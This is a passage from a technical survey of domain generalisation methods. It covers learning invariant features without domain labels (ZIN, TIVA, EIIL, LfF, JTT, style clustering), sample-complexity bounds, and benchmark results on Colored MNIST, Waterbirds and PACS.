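The penalty weight λ must also be large enough. In the stable-shape process, with z as the domain itself and losses measured in bits, shape alone gives a loss of 0.811 and no penalty. Shape and colour together give a loss of 0.511, and knowing the domain lowers it by only 0.0123. The method therefore prefers shape alone only if λ is greater than about (0.811 − 0.511) / 0.0123 ≈ 24. But λ can't be too large, because trained classifiers only approximate the best possible ones and a large λ magnifies the approximation errors.

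Some choices of z can never work. If z groups the examples by class, each group's own predictor is always right because it only has to predict one class, so even the invariant features incur a penalty. Lin and colleagues show that the same problem arises if z is a one-to-one function of the input and class together, or the index of the example in the dataset. Methods that give each example its own freely chosen weight, such as EIIL, fall into this last category.

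The two conditions help to explain the results on real data. In one test, classifiers identified land cover from satellite measurements, training on data from outside Africa and testing on data from Africa. Plain pooled training got 58.3% right. ZIN got 66.1% with latitude and longitude as z but 62.5% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the fact that climate variables themselves carry information about land cover, which violates the first condition. EIIL, which uses no z, reached 64.8%. In another test, classifiers had to recognise smiles in photographs of faces, and smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one annotated attribute as z, the same as for plain pooled training, and rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM, with groups based on gender itself, reached 75.0%. More attributes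 give ρ more ways to expose the spurious cue, as the second condition requires.

The guarantee covers choosing among ready-made features, and an extension covers linearly mixed features. Lin and colleagues have no guarantee for features that a general neural network extracts, which they note is an open problem for IRM even with domain labels.

### A claim to need no domain information

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) appears to contradict Theorem 1, although three of *ZIN*'s four authors also worked on it. Its method, TIVA, learns to divide the data by attributes that are independent of the class, then applies invariant risk minimisation to the groups. The authors prove that this works under data conditions they call mild.

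The two results are compatible if the conditions exclude the alternative processes that Theorem 1 constructs. In the shape and colour example, both features depend on the class, so TIVA would have no attribute to divide the data by. It needs a third attribute, such as the lighting, that is unrelated to the class but varies with the domain. This attribute serves the same purpose as z, except that it comes from the input rather than a separate record.

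An attribute can be independent of the class and still be a bad way to divide the data. Suppose the lighting reverses the relation between shape and class, so that a round shape means class 1 in daylight and class 0 at night. If both shapes are equally common, lighting alone does not predict the class, but lighting and shape together predict it perfectly. Dividing by lighting would then make shape look spurious. TIVA therefore removes the need for separate records by adding an assumption about the data that nobody can fully check from the pool.

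### Many domains or many examples

Even a classifier with perfect domain labels has to generalise from its training domains to new ones. Learning theory usually models this as sampling K source domains from a distribution over domains, then m examples from each source domain. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with road signs in different US states. An algorithm trained on pictures from Florida, Wyoming and Alabama should also do well in other states drawn from the same distribution. Location could predict the type of sign very well at a busy junction in the training data, because signs rarely move, but it would be useless in another state.

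Garg and colleagues give a simple argument for why the number of domains matters. If a learner uses only the first example from each of K source domains, those K examples are independent draws from the overall mixture of domains, so the ordinary guarantees for learning from K examples apply to the average error on new domains. One example per domain is therefore enough if there are enough domains, but when there are few, more examples from the same domains do not make up for the missing ones.

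Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, derive the corresponding rate for plain pooled training. They assume that P(Y | X) is the same in every domain. The excess error is the difference in average error on new domains between the trained classifier and the best classifier of the same type. For typical types of classifier it shrinks in proportion to

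1/√(mK) + 1/√K

The term 1/√(mK) depends on the total number of examples, and 1/√K depends on the number of domains. With 3 domains and 10,000 examples from each, the terms are about 0.006 and 0.58. Collecting ten times as many examples from the same domains reduces the first to 0.002 and leaves the second at 0.58. Spreading the original 30,000 examples over 30 domains leaves the first at 0.006 and reduces the second to 0.18. The formula leaves out constants, so these values are not error rates, but they show which term dominates. A fold of PACS also has three source domains, but its styles are not a random sample from any population of styles, so the formula is at best an analogy there.

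Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a lower bound, for any algorithm, on the number of training domains needed for a small error on new ones. They attribute the failure of specialised methods to beat plain pooled training on DomainBed to a shortage of domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* studies a stricter goal, which is reasonably low error on every domain in a family, seen or unseen, and not only on average. It introduces the domain shattering dimension, which determines how many randomly sampled domains a learner needs. This dimension is closely tied to the VC dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. Every class that is learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable under the stricter goal.

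Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes that the number of examples needed per domain is a/K + b, where K is the number of domains and a and b depend on the target accuracy and the flexibility of the classifiers. This number falls as domains are added, but never below b. The proof wrongly assumes that the best single classifier for all domains has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each domain. Separate fits always do at least as well. Suppose half of the domains label inputs by one rule and the other half by the opposite rule. Any single classifier is then wrong half the time on average, but Zheng's bound on its excess loss shrinks to zero. Where one classifier is best in every domain, the argument of Garg and colleagues shows that there is no such floor on the average error.

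Finding invariant features is subject to a different limit. If every example has its own domain, the domain label adds no information and the data are again plain pairs of input and class, so Theorem 1 applies. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) proves, for example, that REx, a relative of IRM that penalises differences in loss between domains, can miss the invariant feature with probability at least one quarter when domains contain too few examples. One example per domain may therefore be enough for a low average error, but it cannot show which features are stable.

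### Limits on beating plain pooled training

Gouk and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every possible algorithm, which has the same form as their upper bound for plain pooled training, 1/√(mK) + 1/√K. The proof combines two extreme cases. If there is only one domain, the problem is ordinary learning from mK examples. If each domain is a single input repeated m times, the repeats add no information, so the problem is ordinary learning from K examples. An algorithm that has to handle both cases cannot improve on the sum of the two rates, which plain pooled training already achieves.

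The same analysis covers two easier versions of the problem. In the first, any two domains differ by at most a fixed distance. The excess error of pooled training from few domains is then roughly that distance plus the usual error from limited examples, and no algorithm can do much better. In the second, every input that can occur in one domain can occur in all of them, and its probability differs between domains by at most a fixed factor. If the classifiers are also flexible enough to fit the true labels, the error bound no longer depends on the number of domains, so a large sample from one domain is enough.

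*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* reaches a similar conclusion for new domains that mix known sub-groups in different proportions. It treats the problem as a game against an adversary who chooses the next domain, and proves that pooled training, possibly with added noise, is the best strategy in the worst case.

These results help explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found it so hard to beat plain pooled training. But they concern the worst case in a broad class of problems, and they compare rates. A method can still do better on a narrower class if it uses an assumption that holds there. Gouk and colleagues suggest choosing a type of classifier whose predictions do not change under transformations that separate the domains, such as rotation. Every classifier of that type must have this property from the start, because the guarantee does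 not cover using the training data to find classifiers that have it. Where nothing more is known, they recommend stronger regularisation (a stronger preference for simple classifiers) than for data from a single domain.

The lower bounds also don't apply to the shape and colour example, because Gouk and colleagues assume that P(Y | X) is the same in every domain. In the example, when the two features disagree, colour is right 57% of the time in one domain and 75% in the other. Spurious features can make P(Y | X) vary like this even if the class depends on the invariant features in the same way everywhere. In such cases, domain labels supply information that pooled training cannot use, and a method that uses it may do much better on a target domain where the spurious relation reverses.

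### How different the source domains must be

Domain labels help only if the source domains differ in the right way. If colour had matched the class 85% of the time in both domains of the example, the labels would have revealed nothing. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analyse this for a model with d features in total. The class is a linear function of k invariant directions plus noise, and each domain e adds spurious features of the form

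X_sp = μₑ · Y + noise

The vector μₑ sets how strongly each spurious feature follows the class in domain e. If μₑ is the same in every domain, no amount of data identifies the invariant directions. If the differences between the vectors span all d − k spurious directions, the invariant directions are identifiable except in degenerate cases. Spanning them all takes at least d − k + 1 domains, or 17 when 4 of 20 features are invariant. Fewer domains can be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler pattern.

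Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much data is needed. Let Δ be the largest difference between domains in the average value of a spurious feature. If the domains differ in every spurious direction by an amount comparable to Δ, the required number of examples per domain is proportional to

k(d − k) / (K · Δ²)

Halving the difference between the domains therefore quadruples the number of examples needed. In tests on synthetic data, a larger difference helped more than a larger sample. With a difference of 0.1, a fast algorithm found 20% of the invariant features, the same share expected from picking 4 of the 20 features at random. With a difference of 0.6, it found all of them. In a separate comparison, raising the number of examples per domain from 200 to 2,000 increased the share found from 70% to 100%.

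The invariant features may be identifiable and still very hard to find. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate number of examples. Any algorithm that solved them in polynomial time would also solve a sparse recovery problem, which requires finding a few relevant features among many. They assume that no fast algorithm exists for that problem. The assumption resembles well-known ones in complexity theory, but they do not derive it from those. The result is also about worst cases. On their synthetic problems, trying every set of four features needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. This is practical for 20 features, where there are only 4,845 sets to try, but not for the thousands of features in a modern network.

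Zhou and colleagues suggest calculating the correlation between each feature and the class in each domain, which requires domain labels, and checking how much it varies across domains. In the stable-shape process, shape's correlation with the class is 0.5 in both domains, while colour's is 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other. If no feature's correlation varies much, they advise collecting data from more varied domains rather than more data from similar ones.

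### When the correct label depends on the domain

Invariant features are of limited use if the domains disagree about the labels themselves, as annotators do about offensive sentences. Zhu and colleagues call this case posterior drift. They compare the best possible error of a classifier that receives only the input x with that of a classifier that also receives metadata m about the domain, such as the annotator's age. Extra information cannot raise the best possible error, and they prove a lower bound on how much it helps:

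error without metadata − error with metadata ≥ γε / 2

The margin γ is a lower bound on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, given x and m, and ε is the probability that two values of m, drawn independently for the same input, give different most likely classes.

Suppose that two equally large age groups disagree about a fifth of all sentences, and that within each group the more common label has a probability of 80%. Then γ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Two randomly chosen annotators belong to different groups half the time, so ε is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the guaranteed gain is 3 percentage points. The actual gain is 6 points, because metadata raises the classifier's accuracy on the disputed sentences from 50% to 80%.

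This does not contradict the lower bounds of Gouk and colleagues, which assume that P(Y | X) is the same in all domains. The metadata must also be available for the target domain at prediction time. A classifier that uses domain labels only in training, as in IRM, cannot determine which group's answer to give for a new sentence. Where no description of the domain exists, a sample of unlabelled inputs from it can serve as metadata, as in Blanchard and colleagues' original work on blood cells.

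Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on sentences that annotators had rated for sentiment on a five-point scale, with about 40% disagreement. Plain pooled training reached 49.1% accuracy and IRM 48.1%. Adding a description of the annotator to the input raised accuracy to 90.5%. A gain that large suggests the descriptions come close to identifying individual annotators. Using 20 other reviews by the same person as metadata raised average accuracy on the product reviews in *WILDS* only from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers from 55.1% to 56.4%.

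If one classifier is best in every domain, metadata cannot lower the best possible error. Metadata can still help a model that is too limited to represent that classifier, but the benefit disappears as models become more flexible. On PACS, Zhu and colleagues added a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch", to the image features from a pretrained DINOv2 network. Average accuracy on unseen styles rose from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small version of the network and from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large one.

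## Experiments with a misleading cue built in

When a classifier fails on real images from a new domain, many things have changed at once, and nobody knows for certain which of its features were spurious. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a cue in the training images, such as a colour that usually goes with one class, and then changing how the cue relates to the class in the test images. Because the experimenter knows which feature is stable and how often it matches the class, they also know the best accuracy a classifier can reach without the cue.

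### How Colored MNIST is built

The best-known dataset of this kind is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced together with IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They took greyscale images of handwritten digits from MNIST and made each example in four steps.

1. Give the image a provisional class: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this class with a probability of 25%. The result is the final class, so the shape of the digit agrees with the class 75% of the time in every domain.
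3. Copy the final class into a colour code, then flip the code with a probability that depends on the domain: 20% in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Colour therefore agrees with the class 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. This is the stable-shape process from the theory above, with images in place of pairs of binary numbers. Without step 2, shape would predict the class perfectly, and a classifier would gain little from using colour.

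| Classifier | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pooled training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM with domain labels | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Plain pooled training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75 | 75 |

Following colour alone would give 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test, and plain pooled training came close to both. The network must have memorised some of the training images, because its 87.4% training accuracy is higher than any rule could reach on new images from the training domains. The greyscale classifier, which had the same digits and noisy labels, scored 56 points higher in the test domain. Only colour differed, so it must have caused the gap. The style benchmarks don't allow such a firm conclusion, since a sketch differs from a photograph in many ways.

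### Inferring domains from a model's mistakes

EIIL, a three-stage method from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021), replaces the domain labels that IRM needs with groups inferred from an ordinary classifier.

1. Train a reference model on the pool, normally by plain pooled training, and hold it fixed.
2. Divide the training examples into two groups so that the reference model violates IRM's condition as badly as possible.
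3. Train a new model from scratch, using the two groups as pseudo-domains. This stage can use IRM or another method that needs domain labels.

In the second stage, each example i has a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to group e, and the algorithm adjusts these probabilities. Testing whether some other predictor would do better in a group is expensive, so EIIL borrows a shortcut from IRM. It multiplies the reference model's outputs Φ̃(xᵢ) by a number w and checks whether the group's loss would change if w moved away from 1. With N examples in the pool, the loss of group e is

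R̃ₑ(w) = (1/N) · Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(w · Φ̃(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and EIIL chooses the probabilities that make the slope of this loss at w = 1 as steep as possible.

A larger w makes every prediction more confident, which lowers the loss on examples the reference model gets right and raises it on those it gets wrong. These effects roughly cancel over the whole pool because training has already set a suitable scale for the outputs. The slopes are steepest when one group contains the examples the reference model gets right and the other contains its mistakes.

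Suppose the reference model has learned to classify Colored MNIST images by colour. One group contains the 85% of images whose colour matches the class, and the other the remaining 15%. Red images are class 1 in one group and class 0 in the other, so no single predictor based on colour can be best in both. Shape, however, matches the class 75% of the time in each group (0.6375 / 0.85 and 0.1125 / 0.15, from the earlier pooled probabilities). IRM therefore discards colour and keeps shape. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model relies only on the spurious feature, this division violates IRM's condition as much as any division can.

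The inferred groups also differ from each other far more than the original domains do. This may be why EIIL scored slightly higher in the test domain (68.4%) than IRM with the true domain labels (65.5%), although both methods' results varied by more than two points. Plain pooled training scored 13.8%.

### EIIL on Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a harder test in which the planted cue is the background. Its 4,795 training images show birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the classifier has to separate landbirds from waterbirds. Most birds appear on their usual background, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. Bird type and background together define four groups. Researchers report accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, the counterpart of worst-domain accuracy.

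For the third stage, Creager and colleagues used GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% with plain pooled training to 78.7% with EIIL, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. GroupDRO with the true group labels reached 84.6% on the worst group. EIIL also raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0% on a large set of online comments that classifiers had to mark as toxic or harmless.

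The size of the gain on Waterbirds depends on the baseline. Plain pooled training scored 72.6% when Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tuned it for its worst group in *Just Train Twice*. It scored 72.8% with a different network in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2023). That paper chose all settings on a random tenth of the training pool, and so without information about the shift. EIIL scored 68.6% there, below plain training.

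The choice of reference model explains much of this sensitivity. Creager and colleagues found that EIIL worked better on Waterbirds if they stopped training the reference model early, and they suspect that networks learn easy features such as background colour first. Huang and colleagues compared reference models trained for 100 and 500 steps. The longer training gave slightly better accuracy on validation images from the pool (95.8% against 94.7%) but a much worse result on the test groups, so a developer with only pooled data would have picked the wrong reference model.

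### Swapping colour and shape

EIIL succeeds on Colored MNIST because its reference model relies on colour, which is spurious in that dataset. Lin and colleagues built a second dataset, MCOLOR, where colour is not spurious. MCOLOR uses the stable-colour process described earlier, so its pool has the same distribution of shape, colour and class as Colored MNIST's. The table gives accuracy in the test domain, where shape matches the class only 10% of the time.

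| Method | Domain labels in training | Colored MNIST (shape is stable) | MCOLOR (colour is stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooled training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Learning from failure (LfF) | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Plain training on the stable feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

None of the three methods without domain labels does well on both datasets. Plain pooled training follows colour on both. LfF, which gives more weight to examples a biased network gets wrong, mostly does the same. EIIL divides the pool the same way on both and ends up following shape.

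The trade-off between accuracy on the two datasets is almost exact. The expected accuracies on the two datasets add up to 85 for a classifier that always follows shape and 95 for one that always follows colour. Any mixture of the two rules has a total between these. The observed totals are 94.6 for plain training, 85.0 for EIIL and 95.4 for LfF, compared with 100 for random guessing and 151.1 for IRM. Averaged over the two datasets, the label-free methods did slightly worse than guessing.

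Each method without domain labels relies on an assumption about which cue is spurious. EIIL works only if the most predictive feature in the pooled data is spurious, and plain pooled training works only if that feature is stable. Someone who knows how the data were generated may have good reason to accept one of these assumptions.

Domain labels do not guarantee success. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tested IRM, which uses domain labels, on versions of Colored MNIST in which colour is the invariant feature, and found that its gradient penalty can fail on them. The penalty only approximates IRM's full condition, so a model can satisfy it without being invariant.

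### When the reference model relies on the stable feature

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL's assumption by varying the share of labels that step 2 of the construction flips. With more than 20% flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than plain pooled training. Below 10%, plain pooled training did well and EIIL failed.

The failure follows from how EIIL groups the images. If only 5% of labels are flipped, shape matches the class 95% of the time, so the reference model relies on shape. EIIL then groups the images by whether their shape matches the class. Colour matches the class 85% of the time in both groups, so it looks stable, and the new model relies on colour instead of shape. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a hand-coded rule that follows colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

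Simulated data from Lin and colleagues show the same pattern. A stable feature predicts the class equally well throughout, while the reliability of a spurious feature changes halfway through the recording period. The table gives mean accuracy over four test domains, in which the spurious feature is right between 10% and 99.9% of the time. The second column gives the spurious feature's average reliability over the two halves of the training period.

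| Stable feature right (%) | Spurious feature right in training (%) | Plain pooled training | EIIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 85 | 75.4 | 38.4 |
| 90 | 90 | 68.7 | 50.8 |
| 90 | 95 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| 80 | 85 | 59.7 | 64.9 |
| 80 | 90 | 55.9 | 68.4 |
| 80 | 95 | 52.9 | 70.1 |

EIIL beats plain training only in the rows where the spurious feature is the more reliable one in training, and its advantage grows with the difference in reliability. In the first row, where the stable feature is more reliable, EIIL scores 37 points lower than plain training. A developer would need to know which row matches their data before choosing EIIL.

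Huang and colleagues designed EDNIL to depend less on the reference model. It trains a network with several output layers, assigns each example to the layer that predicts it best, and treats the resulting groups as pseudo-domains. It also penalises groups that merely separate the classes. On Waterbirds, it reached 78.6% accuracy on the worst group, ten points above EIIL in the same comparison. On a version of Colored MNIST with 20% label noise, it scored 75.2% in the hardest test domain, matching IRM with ideal groups, while EIIL scored 63.1%. But EDNIL learns from inputs and classes alone, so the theorem of Lin and colleagues applies to it too.

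### Giving more weight to a biased model's mistakes

Other methods skip the pseudo-domains and give extra weight to the examples that a biased model gets wrong. One is LfF, from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), which is based on an experiment with a different dataset also called Colored MNIST. The task is to name the digit, and in 99% of the training images the digit has its usual colour. A network trained on these images named only 50.3% of digits correctly in a test set where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour instead, the correlation did no harm, and the network got 99.97% right. Nam and colleagues concluded that a cue misleads a network only if it is easier to learn than the intended feature, and they found that the network learns such a cue early in training.

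LfF trains two networks at the same time. The biased network uses the loss (1 − p^q) / q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, this loss gives more influence to examples that the network already gets right, which strengthens whatever it learned first. The second network uses cross-entropy, with each example weighted by

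W = L_B / (L_B + L_D)

where L_B and L_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the second network on that example. To take invented numbers, an image with the usual colour might have losses of 0.1 and 0.9, which gives it a weight of 0.1. An image with an unusual colour might have losses of 4 and 1, and so a weight of 0.8.

With 99.5% of the training images in their usual colours, LfF raised accuracy on the balanced test set from 35.3% to 63.4%. GroupDRO, which used the colour labels, reached 59.7%. But LfF scored only 21.2% in the swap experiment on the Colored MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues. Label noise may be part of the reason. Among images whose colour doesn't match their label, a quarter also have a shape that doesn't match it, so some of the extra weight goes to mislabelled examples.

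The biased network also has to keep relying on the misleading cue. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) gives an example from a related method. With 5% of the digits in unusual colours, a classifier meant to learn only colour reached about 90% test accuracy after ten passes through the data. It had learned the digits as well, so training had to stop after a single pass.

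Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler method, Just Train Twice (JTT). It trains an ordinary model for a limited time, collects the training examples that the model gets wrong, and trains a second model in which those examples count several times. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the collected mistakes, so JTT gives much more weight to a group that ordinary training handles poorly. The choice of images within each group matters little, since worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when Liu and colleagues replaced each collected example with a random one from the same group.

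JTT and LfF use no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues used group labels on a separate validation set to choose the settings. The table shows worst-group accuracy with and without these validation labels. In the second dataset, CelebA, the task is to recognise from photographs of celebrities whether they have blond hair, which is correlated with gender.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
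|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

Plain pooled training, also tuned on the worst group, reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Both methods did worse than this baseline when tuned without group labels. The number of labels needed can be small, although someone must still know which cue to label. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a validation set of only 119 images, but fell to 76.0% with half as many.

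### How far planted cues resemble real shifts

Experiments like these can show that a cue caused a failure and whether a method removes its influence. The experimenter chooses the cue, its strength and its reversal in the test domain, so the results do not measure how often real shifts involve such a cue.

One way to compare them with other datasets is to measure the type of shift. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish two types. In a correlation shift, the same features occur in training and test, but their relation to the class changes. In a diversity shift, some features occur in only one of the two, as when sketches are absent from training. Let p and q be the training and test distributions, and z a feature that does not determine the class. The two measures are

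D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one of the two

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over values of z that occur in both

Diversity shift (D_div) and correlation shift (D_cor) both range from 0 to 1. In Colored MNIST, red and green are about equally common in training and test, so D_div is about 0. D_cor is the change in how often colour matches the class, 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. Ye and colleagues estimated both quantities for real datasets by training a network to tell training images from test images and analysing its features. They found mainly diversity shift in PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17. Success on Colored MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on unseen styles or hospitals.

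A gain on Colored MNIST may not even carry over to other correlation shifts. In the same study, IRM scored 60.2% on Colored MNIST, against 29.9% for plain pooled training. On a version of CelebA with a correlation shift, IRM did worse than pooled training, scoring 85.4% against 87.2%. On NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, it scored 73.3% against 72.1%, a difference smaller than the margins of error.

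Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found similar disagreement among benchmarks for misleading cues. The best of 22 methods on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another set of photographs. They propose a statistic, K, to measure how much a cue contributes to a dataset's difficulty. They train one model with plain pooled training and another with more weight on small groups. K is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst group. A high K means that discouraging the use of the cue helps a lot. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.80 for Colored MNIST and −0.47 for NICO++.

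Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of the developer's own data. Calculating K requires group labels, so a developer with only pooled data would first have to guess what the misleading cue is and label at least some examples for it.

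## Image styles and the guessing of domains by clustering

Researchers working on images usually guess that the misleading cue is style, meaning the colours, textures and lines that distinguish a photograph of a horse from a sketch of one. Most methods for images group pictures that look alike and treat each group as a pseudo-domain, whereas EIIL groups training examples by the mistakes of a biased model.

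### Why a change of style causes errors

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids called channels, and each channel measures how strongly one pattern occurs at each position in the image. The early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, patches of colour and fine textures, which later layers combine into parts of objects. A sketch consists of thin lines on white paper, so many early channels take values that are rare in photographs, paintings and cartoons. Later layers trained only on those three styles can respond wrongly to these unfamiliar values.

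Research on style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, provided a simple way to measure style using the mean and standard deviation of each channel across all positions. Replacing a photograph's means and standard deviations with those of a painting gives it the painting's style but leaves its content recognisable. In *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) calculated these statistics for a ResNet-18 network trained on all four PACS styles. The statistics clearly separated the styles in the first of the network's four blocks of layers. The first three blocks contained information about the domain, and the last contained information about the class.

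Their training method, MixStyle, gives each image a blend of its own style and another image's. If x stands for the features of one image and x̃ for those of its partner, the early layers pass on

(λσ(x) + (1 − λ)σ(x̃)) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + λμ(x) + (1 − λ)μ(x̃)

Here μ and σ are the channel means and standard deviations, and λ is a random weight between 0 and 1. Drawing partners at random from the pool, which needs no domain labels, raised average accuracy on PACS from 79.5% to 82.8%. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.3% on paintings and from 69.2% to 73.8% on sketches. Choosing partners from a different labelled domain raised the average to 83.7%. When Zhou and colleagues also mixed the statistics in the last block, accuracy fell to 75.6%, as expected if that block encodes the class. These results are good evidence that sensitivity to style statistics causes some of the errors on unseen styles.

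### Hiding the pseudo-domain from the classifier

Matsuura and Harada use the same statistics to guess the domains. Their method repeats four steps in every epoch (one pass through the training data).

1. **Measure style.** For each channel c of a layer with height H and width W, calculate

   μ_c = (1/HW) · Σ_h Σ_w x_chw

   σ_c = √[(1/HW) · Σ_h Σ_w (x_chw − μ_c)² + ε]

   where ε is a small constant. Join the means and standard deviations from two early layers into one list per image. The list has 384 numbers in ResNet-18, which the method reduces to 256.
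2. **Cluster.** Run k-means on the lists. This algorithm assigns each image to the nearest of K̂ centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats. Call the resulting cluster number aᵢ. The developer chooses K̂ in advance.
3. **Match the clusters to those of the previous epoch.** K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 1 may contain the images that made up cluster 2 an epoch ago. Find the renumbering π that maximises the share of images that keep their old pseudo-domain d̂′ᵢ,

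   (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[d̂′ᵢ = π(aᵢ)]

   and set the new pseudo-domain d̂ᵢ to π(aᵢ). Without this step, the training signal would change abruptly between epochs.
4. **Train.** Update the network for one epoch with the losses below.

The network consists of a feature extractor F_f, a classifier F_c and a domain discriminator F_d, which predicts the pseudo-domain from the features. With p(yᵢ) as the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class and q(d̂ᵢ) as the probability that the discriminator gives to the image's pseudo-domain, the losses are

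L_cls = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ)

L_adv = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log q(d̂ᵢ)

L_ent = (1/N) · Σᵢ (entropy of the classifier's probabilities for image i)

Training then solves two problems at once:

minimise L_cls + λ(L_ent − L_adv) over F_f and F_c

minimise L_adv over F_d

The discriminator gets better at recognising the pseudo-domain, while the minus sign pushes the feature extractor towards features that make the pseudo-domain harder to recognise. The clustering can still use style because it takes features from early layers, where style remains even as it disappears from the final features. Adversarial training tends to leave features close to the boundaries between classes, and the entropy loss counteracts this by rewarding confident predictions. The published formula has a minus sign in front of the entropy, which would reward unsure predictions, the opposite of its stated purpose. The weight λ equals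 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the completed fraction of training. It rises from 0 at the start to 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through.

Hiding the pseudo-domain makes classification harder if the classes are not equally common in every cluster. Suppose horses make up 60% of one cluster and 20% of another of the same size. A picture of a horse is then three times as likely to come from the first cluster as from the second, so any feature that identifies horses also helps to predict the cluster. The adversarial loss penalises such features, although the classifier needs them.

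### Results on PACS and an independent rerun

Matsuura and Harada averaged five repetitions of the leave-one-domain-out test. Zhang, Ragab and Sagarna later ran the published code three times for *Robust Domain-Free Domain Generalization with Class-Aware Alignment* (2021). The table gives the ResNet-18 accuracy from both studies. Matsuura and Harada's results are for two pseudo-domains.

| Unseen style | Pooled training, original | Clustering method, original | Pooled training, rerun | Clustering method, rerun |
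|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 78.34 | 81.28 | 78.73 | 78.99 |
| Cartoon | 75.02 | 77.16 | 74.30 | 77.06 |
| Sketch | 65.24 | 72.29 | 76.19 | 62.56 |
| Photo | 96.21 | 96.09 | 94.55 | 95.41 |
| Average | 78.70 | 81.71 | 80.94 | 78.51 |

The original paper gives 81.83 as the clustering method's average, but the method's accuracies on the four styles average 81.71. Sketches account for 7.05 of the 12.01 points gained across the four styles, or 59%. Accuracy on photographs fell slightly.

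In the rerun, the method scored 13.6 points below pooled training on sketches. Zhang and colleagues noted irregular results on this style and pointed to its white backgrounds, which the other styles lack. Their pooled baseline on sketches was also 11 points higher than the original one. They randomly converted some training images to greyscale, which may already have taught the network to classify without colour. On the other three styles, the average gain was 1.7 points in the original study and 1.3 in the rerun. The small gain on those styles therefore looks repeatable, unlike the original's large gain on sketches.

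### Inferred domains against the true ones

Matsuura and Harada also removed parts of their method one at a time. For this they used AlexNet, an older network, with three pseudo-domains.

| Version | Average accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | 72.25 |
| Without the adversarial loss | 72.40 |
| Clustering on a layer's raw output instead of style statistics | 72.48 |
| Without the entropy loss | 73.52 |
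| Clusters fixed at the start of training | 73.59 |
| True domain labels in place of clusters | 74.08 |
| Full method | 74.38 |

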